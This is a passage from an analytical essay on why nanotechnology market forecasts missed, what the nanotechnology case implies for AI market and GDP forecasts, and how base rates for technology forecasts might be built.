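Lux blamed the recession when it cut its 2015 forecast in 2009, but the recession seems to explain only a minor part of the miss. Pharmaceutical Processing World gives Lux's 2004 forecast for 2009 as $292 billion. Even during the recession, the $254 billion that Roco reported for that year was only 13% lower. Had the market reached $292 billion in 2009 and then grown as fast as it actually did, it would have reached about $1.8 trillion in 2014, still more than $700 billion short of the forecast. Most of the miss came from growth between 2009 and 2014, which was about 45% a year instead of the 55% or so that Lux had expected. A slow recovery may explain some of that difference.

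New materials also took longer to get into factories than the forecasters expected. *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* describes the obstacles. Its author, Tim Harper, founded the consultancy Cientifica and co-founded NanoSight, which made instruments for measuring nanoparticles. A supplier had to show that it could make the same material repeatedly, and that the material kept its useful property when made at scale. Customers then had to test the material in their own products and processes, often before anyone had agreed on standard tests. Purchasing managers wanted a second supplier, and insurers wanted to know the risks. Any of these steps could delay or end a sale.

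Flynn's presentation gives the example of Konarka, which made solar cells from organic materials. Its best cell converted almost 6% of light into electricity, but its products at the time converted about 3% and cost an estimated $10 to $12 per watt. Lux expected the whole market for organic solar cells to be worth only $159 million in 2020. Newcomers also had to compete with makers of conventional panels, who kept cutting their costs.

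In 2014, GAO, the congressional watchdog, described a funding gap between proving a process in the laboratory and running it in a factory. Governments and universities funded the early work and companies funded the late work, but too little money went to the stage in between. Venture capital did not fill the gap well, because many funds last five to seven years and most nanotechnology applications took longer than that to find a market.

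The more ambitious products were later still. Roco's 2011 slides set out four generations, with dates for the start of prototyping and commercialisation:

- passive nanostructures, such as coatings and reinforced plastics, from about 2000
- active ones, such as targeted drugs and three-dimensional transistors, from about 2005
- systems of nanoscale parts that assemble under guidance, from about 2010
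- molecular devices designed atom by atom, from about 2015 to 2020

The first two generations arrived, though the medical products were slow to appear. The later two are harder to find on sale. Roco listed general methods for designing materials among the objectives "not fully realized after ten years". Ouellette wrote in 2015 that the most promising uses of carbon nanotubes, which rely on the electrical properties of individual tubes, were still many steps from the market. In 2011 Roco expected mass application after about 2020, but by 2023 he was estimating that diffusion through the economy would become the dominant stage in the 2030s.

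Roco's estimates for individual industries also suggest delay. The 2001 report assumed that half of drug production would depend on nanotechnology within 10 to 15 years. His 2023 paper puts the share of US pharmaceutical revenue that nanotechnology affected at about 15% in 2010 and 50% in 2020. By his estimates, the drug industry therefore reached the halfway mark five to ten years late. Yet the total across all industries arrived two years early, which suggests that other products made up the difference.

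### Products that dropped the label

Harper writes, "Nanotechnology did not fail. The investment bubble failed. The label faded." He argues that other industries absorbed the useful parts, and that customers had no reason to care what scale the engineers worked at. Quantum dots went into television displays, and people bought the televisions for the picture. Oxford Nanopore reads DNA by passing it through nanoscale holes, but its customers think of it as a sequencing company.

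Harper has some reason to prefer this account, because Cientifica had forecast $2.95 trillion for 2015 and a mistake about the label is less embarrassing than one about the market. He concedes, however, that some of the technologies never found enough buyers. NanoInk had serious scientists, credible investors and an elegant method of writing patterns with a microscopic pen, but it could not sell enough machines.

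People with less at stake also provide good evidence for absorption. *Time* reported in 2015 that many surviving companies had started calling themselves materials, semiconductor or biopharmaceutical firms. The start-up Innovalight had planned to make solar panels, but in 2008 it switched to selling a nanocrystal silicon ink to existing panel makers, and DuPont bought it in 2011. Even Lux no longer used the label for its research services. Flynn's 2012 presentation, which includes the question "why no nano?" on one slide, lists services covering solar components, water, electric vehicles and a dozen other subjects, none with "nano" in its name.

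The exchange-traded fund that tracked Lux's nanotechnology index did worse than the S&P 500 in seven of eight years. Invesco closed it in 2014, the year in which Lux put sales of nano-enabled products at $1.6 trillion. Most of those sales belonged to large manufacturers that would have been selling cars, drugs and computers anyway, so nano-enabled revenue could reach a trillion dollars without nanotechnology companies making much money.

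### The estimates for 2022

Absorption makes the market harder to measure, as a more recent attempt shows. In 2023 the National Nanotechnology Initiative commissioned a consultancy, the Parnin Group, to estimate nanotechnology's impact on the US economy. Parnin identified products and their makers, then added up revenues using company filings, patents and labour statistics. Kiley, who works for the initiative's coordination office, reports that the estimate for 2022 was $67 billion to $83 billion.

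This left out many large companies, in fields such as drugs, cosmetics and oil refining, for which nanotechnology is only part of the business. When Parnin added semiconductors and microelectronics, the estimate rose to between $268 billion and $297 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the larger figure therefore comes from one industry. Kiley justifies including it by saying that every competitive chip had nanoscale features by 2022. That is true, but the estimate then counts the industry's whole revenue, on the same grounds as in 2001.

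Kiley also compares the narrow estimate of nearly $1 trillion in revenue over two decades with about $40 billion of federal spending on the initiative, and credits the spending with a "tremendous multiplier effect". The comparison does not establish such an effect, because revenue is not profit and some of these products would have existed without the programme.

Roco's 2023 paper puts US revenue at $750 billion in 2020. This is at least two and a half times Parnin's estimate with semiconductors and at least nine times the estimate without them, although Parnin's estimate is for 2022. Roco's world figures for 2020 are $3 trillion and 6 million workers, which he labels as a survey in his table. He gave the same two figures for 2020 in his 2011 slides, but labelled them an extrapolation.

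## What the nanotechnology case can and cannot say about AI forecasts

Several writers have used nanotechnology as a warning about AI, but few examine the methods behind the market forecasts. Tim Harper is an exception, because he used to sell them at Cientifica. In 2026 he recalled that the big totals got consultants meetings with investors and ministers but were little help in deciding what to do next. He sees the same weakness in AI market forecasts. "AI" can mean data-centre chips, call-centre automation, drug discovery tools or military systems, and a total covering all of them doesn't help a founder decide whom to sell to. He would rather know which customer has a budget and a reason to switch. He also warns that the comparison with nanotechnology becomes lazy if pushed too far.

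Venkatesh Ranjan, whom the Roots of Progress Institute describes as a molecular biophysicist, makes a longer comparison in *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an undated essay from about 2026. Ranjan argues that nanotechnology survived because companies could drop its early promises. The public had expected tiny machines that build things atom by atom, but the products that worked were mostly chemistry and sold without the nanotechnology label. AI companies may find it harder to drop their promises, because the idea of a thinking machine is in the field's name and a chatbot's conversation is both the demonstration and the product. Ranjan expects that valuations would fall violently if the public stopped believing in human-level AI.

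His argument is about what would follow a disappointment, and he says explicitly that he isn't predicting one. (He also credits the $1 trillion forecast to NIST in 2002, so people are still changing the details of that number.)

Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?*, published in January 2025 just after the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion of market value, compares the language used to promote nanotechnology and AI. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson had called nanotechnology the next phase of Moore's law, the long-running increase in transistors per chip, and likened its importance to the Industrial Revolution. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later wrote about AI in much the same terms. The resemblance is real, but it's weak evidence about AI's prospects, because people promote technologies this way whether or not they succeed. According to *Quote dump for Megamistakes*,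 Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1968 that there seemed to be no real limit to the computer industry's growth, and he was roughly right.

Jeffrey Funk, a consultant and former professor who studies the economics of new technologies, looks at sales instead. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, Funk (2019) compares the NSF's $1 trillion forecast with a market for graphene and carbon nanotubes of far less than $5 billion. The comparison covers only those two materials, so it makes the forecast look even further off than BCC's count does. He is more convincing when he argues that consultants, universities, venture capitalists and online publications all gain from excitement about a technology, and that few of them lose much when a forecast fails.

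In *Blinded by the Hype* (2022), Vinsel and Funk proposed judging technologies by market size rather than by hype, because people buy what they find useful. By 2000, internet software was earning $282 billion a year in 2020 dollars, while AI was earning only $17 billion when they wrote. The test was sensible, but AI now does much better on it. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

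### From one case to a base rate

Nanotechnology is a single case, so it provides very little evidence about how often, or by how much, forecasts of a given kind have been wrong. That figure is called a base rate, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is called the reference class.

Suppose an analyst starts by treating every failure rate for trillion-dollar forecasts, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After she sees one failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives a (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%, chance that the next forecast fails, but her 90% range for the underlying failure rate runs from 22% to 97%. If she instead accepts the NSF's view that its forecast came true, the same rule gives 33%. Her answer therefore depends mostly on whether she counts finished goods or materials, a question about how to define nanotechnology that has nothing to do with AI.

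People cite nanotechnology because they remember it as a disappointment, so it is not a random sample of past forecasts. Someone arguing the other side could cite solar power. According to strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, the International Energy Agency's forecasts for solar lagged behind its growth for 15 years running. Roco was right that early estimates of information technology had been too low, but he was promoting nanotechnology and also chose a precedent that suited him.

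A proper base rate would require a list of market forecasts chosen without looking at their outcomes. Nobody seems to have compiled one for trillion-dollar forecasts across recent technologies. The closest study is a 1986 review by Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars, which covered about 20 years of growth-market forecasts and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. Schnaars expanded the work into a book, *Megamistakes*, which put the success rate at about 20%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* (1989).

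Other researchers have studied when technologies arrive rather than how much they sell. Kott and Perconti (2018) review this work in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* and note how little of it there is. In one study they describe, Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. In another, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, whether early or late.

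Other studies cover short-range forecasts. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that the magazine's yearly outlooks usually got the direction right. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* reports how accurate companies said their sales forecasts were a year after launch.

| Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth markets, 1960s to 1980s (Schnaars) | Came true | About 20% |
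| Technology events, 11 or more years ahead (Fye) | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Technology events, up to 10 years ahead (Fye) | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Computers and communications, 33 years ahead (Albright) | Judged correct | About 80% |
| Other fields, 33 years ahead (Albright) | Judged correct | Under 50% |
| Industry outlooks, one year ahead (*Business Week*) | Right direction | 80% |
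| Sales of new-to-the-world products | Average accuracy | 40% |
| Sales after cost improvements | Average accuracy | 72% |

An analyst could therefore defend almost any starting estimate between 14% and 80%. Longer horizons and newer products seem to make forecasts worse, which counts against ten-year AI forecasts. But the errors need not all be optimistic. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasters overestimated the time a technology would take as often as they underestimated it.

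Schnaars thought most growth-market forecasts were "grossly optimistic", but *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply?* quotes him as saying that computers were the only industry where dazzling predictions had consistently come true. AI runs on computers, so it may belong with this exception, which would weaken the sceptics' case. But the exception isn't fully reliable, since Doering's chip forecast came from the same industry and was about double the outcome.

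Many of the forecasts that Schnaars marked as failures were also early rather than wrong. In 1968 one executive expected fax machine sales to reach 500,000 within a few years, but they took until 1987 to reach nearly 300,000. The picture telephone is a more useful example for AI. A 1969 study for AT&T predicted 3 million of them in the United States by 1985, earning $5 billion. Video calling eventually became common, but as a feature of computers and phones that people were buying anyway, so the forecasters were wrong about who would be paid for it.

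### Four kinds of AI figure

AI forecasts come in at least four kinds, and a trillion dollars means something different in each.

The narrowest measure is sales by AI firms. In November 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028. Sceptics had good reason to discount this, since it was the company's own projection and rested largely on expected demand from businesses. But Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it nearly reached its 2028 figure two years early. Lux's nanotechnology forecast erred in the opposite direction and was about 60% too high by its own definition, though these are only two cases.

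Forecasts of spending on chips and data centres measure what companies invest. In *The cost of compute* (April 2025), McKinsey estimated that AI would require $5.2 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. It projected demand for computing capacity and calculated the cost of meeting it, assuming 125 gigawatts of new capacity in the $5.2 trillion case, which works out to about $42 billion per gigawatt. These totals cover several years, so they are not comparable with the size of a yearly market. They also depend on builders' expectations, and chipmakers earn revenue from a data centre even if it never finds enough customers.

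Products containing AI are the closest equivalent of nano-enabled products. In September 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would be nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and more than $2 trillion in 2026. It added up spending on categories of goods and services. The 2025 total included $298 billion for smartphones that can run generative AI and $90 billion for AI-capable personal computers, but only $14 billion for generative AI models themselves. Most buyers of those phones would have bought a phone anyway. Gartner also listed AI processors ($209 billion) separately from the servers that contain them ($268 billion), so unless its analysts removed the overlap, it counted some chips twice.

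The last kind is an effect on GDP, which measures extra output across the whole economy rather than anyone's sales.

A subscription shows how easily the first three kinds overlap. Suppose a household pays an AI firm $100, the firm pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30. The three companies' sales total $190, although the household spent only $100. If the chipmaker bought no inputs, the value added totals $100, with $40 at the AI firm, $30 at the cloud company and $30 at the chipmaker.

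In practice, chips last for several years, so statisticians treat them as an investment by the cloud company, not as an input it has used up. GDP then includes the $30 of chips as well as the $100 subscription. If the chips were imported, statisticians subtract the $30. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money was spent on imports.

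### High and low forecasts for GDP

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on GDP is now mostly of historical interest. *Sizing the Prize* (2017), by the accountancy firm PwC, used a model of the world economy to estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2030, making it 14% larger than it would otherwise be. It attributed $6.6 trillion of this to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more, better or more personalised goods. PwC published the estimate five years before ChatGPT was released, so its analysts could not have modelled today's systems in any detail.

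People have since described PwC's estimate of the extra GDP from AI as the sales of an industry. Klement, an investment writer, rejects a report's claim that AI will be a "$15.7 trillion industry by 2030", a number that matches PwC's. Descriptions of the nanotechnology forecast changed in much the same way, from the value of products affected by nanotechnology to an impact on the global economy.

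Goldman Sachs is the usual source for a high forecast. In 2023 its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. They judged how many of the tasks in each occupation AI could do, then added the output of workers who would move to other jobs. In August 2025 the bank estimated that AI would raise labour productivity in rich countries by about 15% once companies had fully adopted it. The bank gave no date for full adoption, so there is no year by which the forecast could really be judged late.

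Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a similar approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got a far smaller answer. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14.4% on average:

20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

This is the total gain in productivity over ten years, after allowing for the capital and labour that companies use. With extra investment, he expected GDP to rise by 1.1% to 1.6%.

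Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on its three inputs. If each were about 2.2 times larger, the result would be 7%, the same as Goldman's figure, instead of 0.66%. The comparison is loose because Goldman was estimating world GDP. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and his 23% from a study of computer vision. AI can do much more now, so his inputs are probably too low. He also left out gains from new products and faster scientific research, which could be the largest.

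But better AI doesn't automatically make the high forecasts right, because companies still have to reorganise work around it. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, allowing for gradual adoption. This estimate is much closer to Acemoglu's than to Goldman's.

All these AI forecasts are hard to check because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI. In 2030, economists will have to use another model to estimate whether PwC's forecast was right. The nanotechnology forecasts mostly avoided this problem because people could count nano-enabled products, even if they counted generously. But Roco's claim that nanotechnology would add at least 1% a year to productivity had the same problem, and nobody ever checked it.

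### Where AI differs from nanotechnology

The strongest reason to think the precedent misleads is that AI firms sell the technology itself, whereas specialist nanotechnology companies earned little of the total attributed to nanotechnology. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. An analyst can check that in a securities filing without deciding how much of a car's value to attribute to AI. The main lesson of the nanotechnology case therefore hardly applies to forecasts of AI firms' sales.

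The nanotechnology precedent applies much better to the broad totals. An AI phone and a drug discovered partly with AI raise the same question as a car with nanocomposite mouldings, which is how much of the product's value to attribute to the technology. As with the $100 dose, the useful number is how much better or cheaper the product is than the one it replaced. AI forecasters also have the same incentives as nanotechnology forecasters had.

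The measured gains so far give sceptics some support. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. AI vendors' sales can grow quickly while their customers' profits don't, perhaps because those customers are still experimenting or because competition forces them to pass the savings on to their own customers. Productivity gains from earlier technologies also took years to appear. These figures therefore fit either a slow start or a disappointment, but they don't yet fit the high GDP forecasts.

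Investment is the other large difference. Ranjan puts US government funding for the National Nanotechnology Initiative at about $45 billion over 25 years. Gizmodo counted billions of dollars of venture capital for nanotechnology and hundreds of billions for AI. The extra money for AI should speed up adoption, and it has already paid for much more computing capacity than a government programme could have. But it doesn't show that the forecasts are right, because investors may be relying on them.

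A revenue shortfall on the scale of Lux's would be far more expensive for AI than it was for nanotechnology. When nanotechnology revenue fell $1 trillion short of Lux's forecast, few companies had borrowed or built on the assumption that the forecast would come true. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its current rate. The company can probably meet these commitments if it keeps growing quickly.
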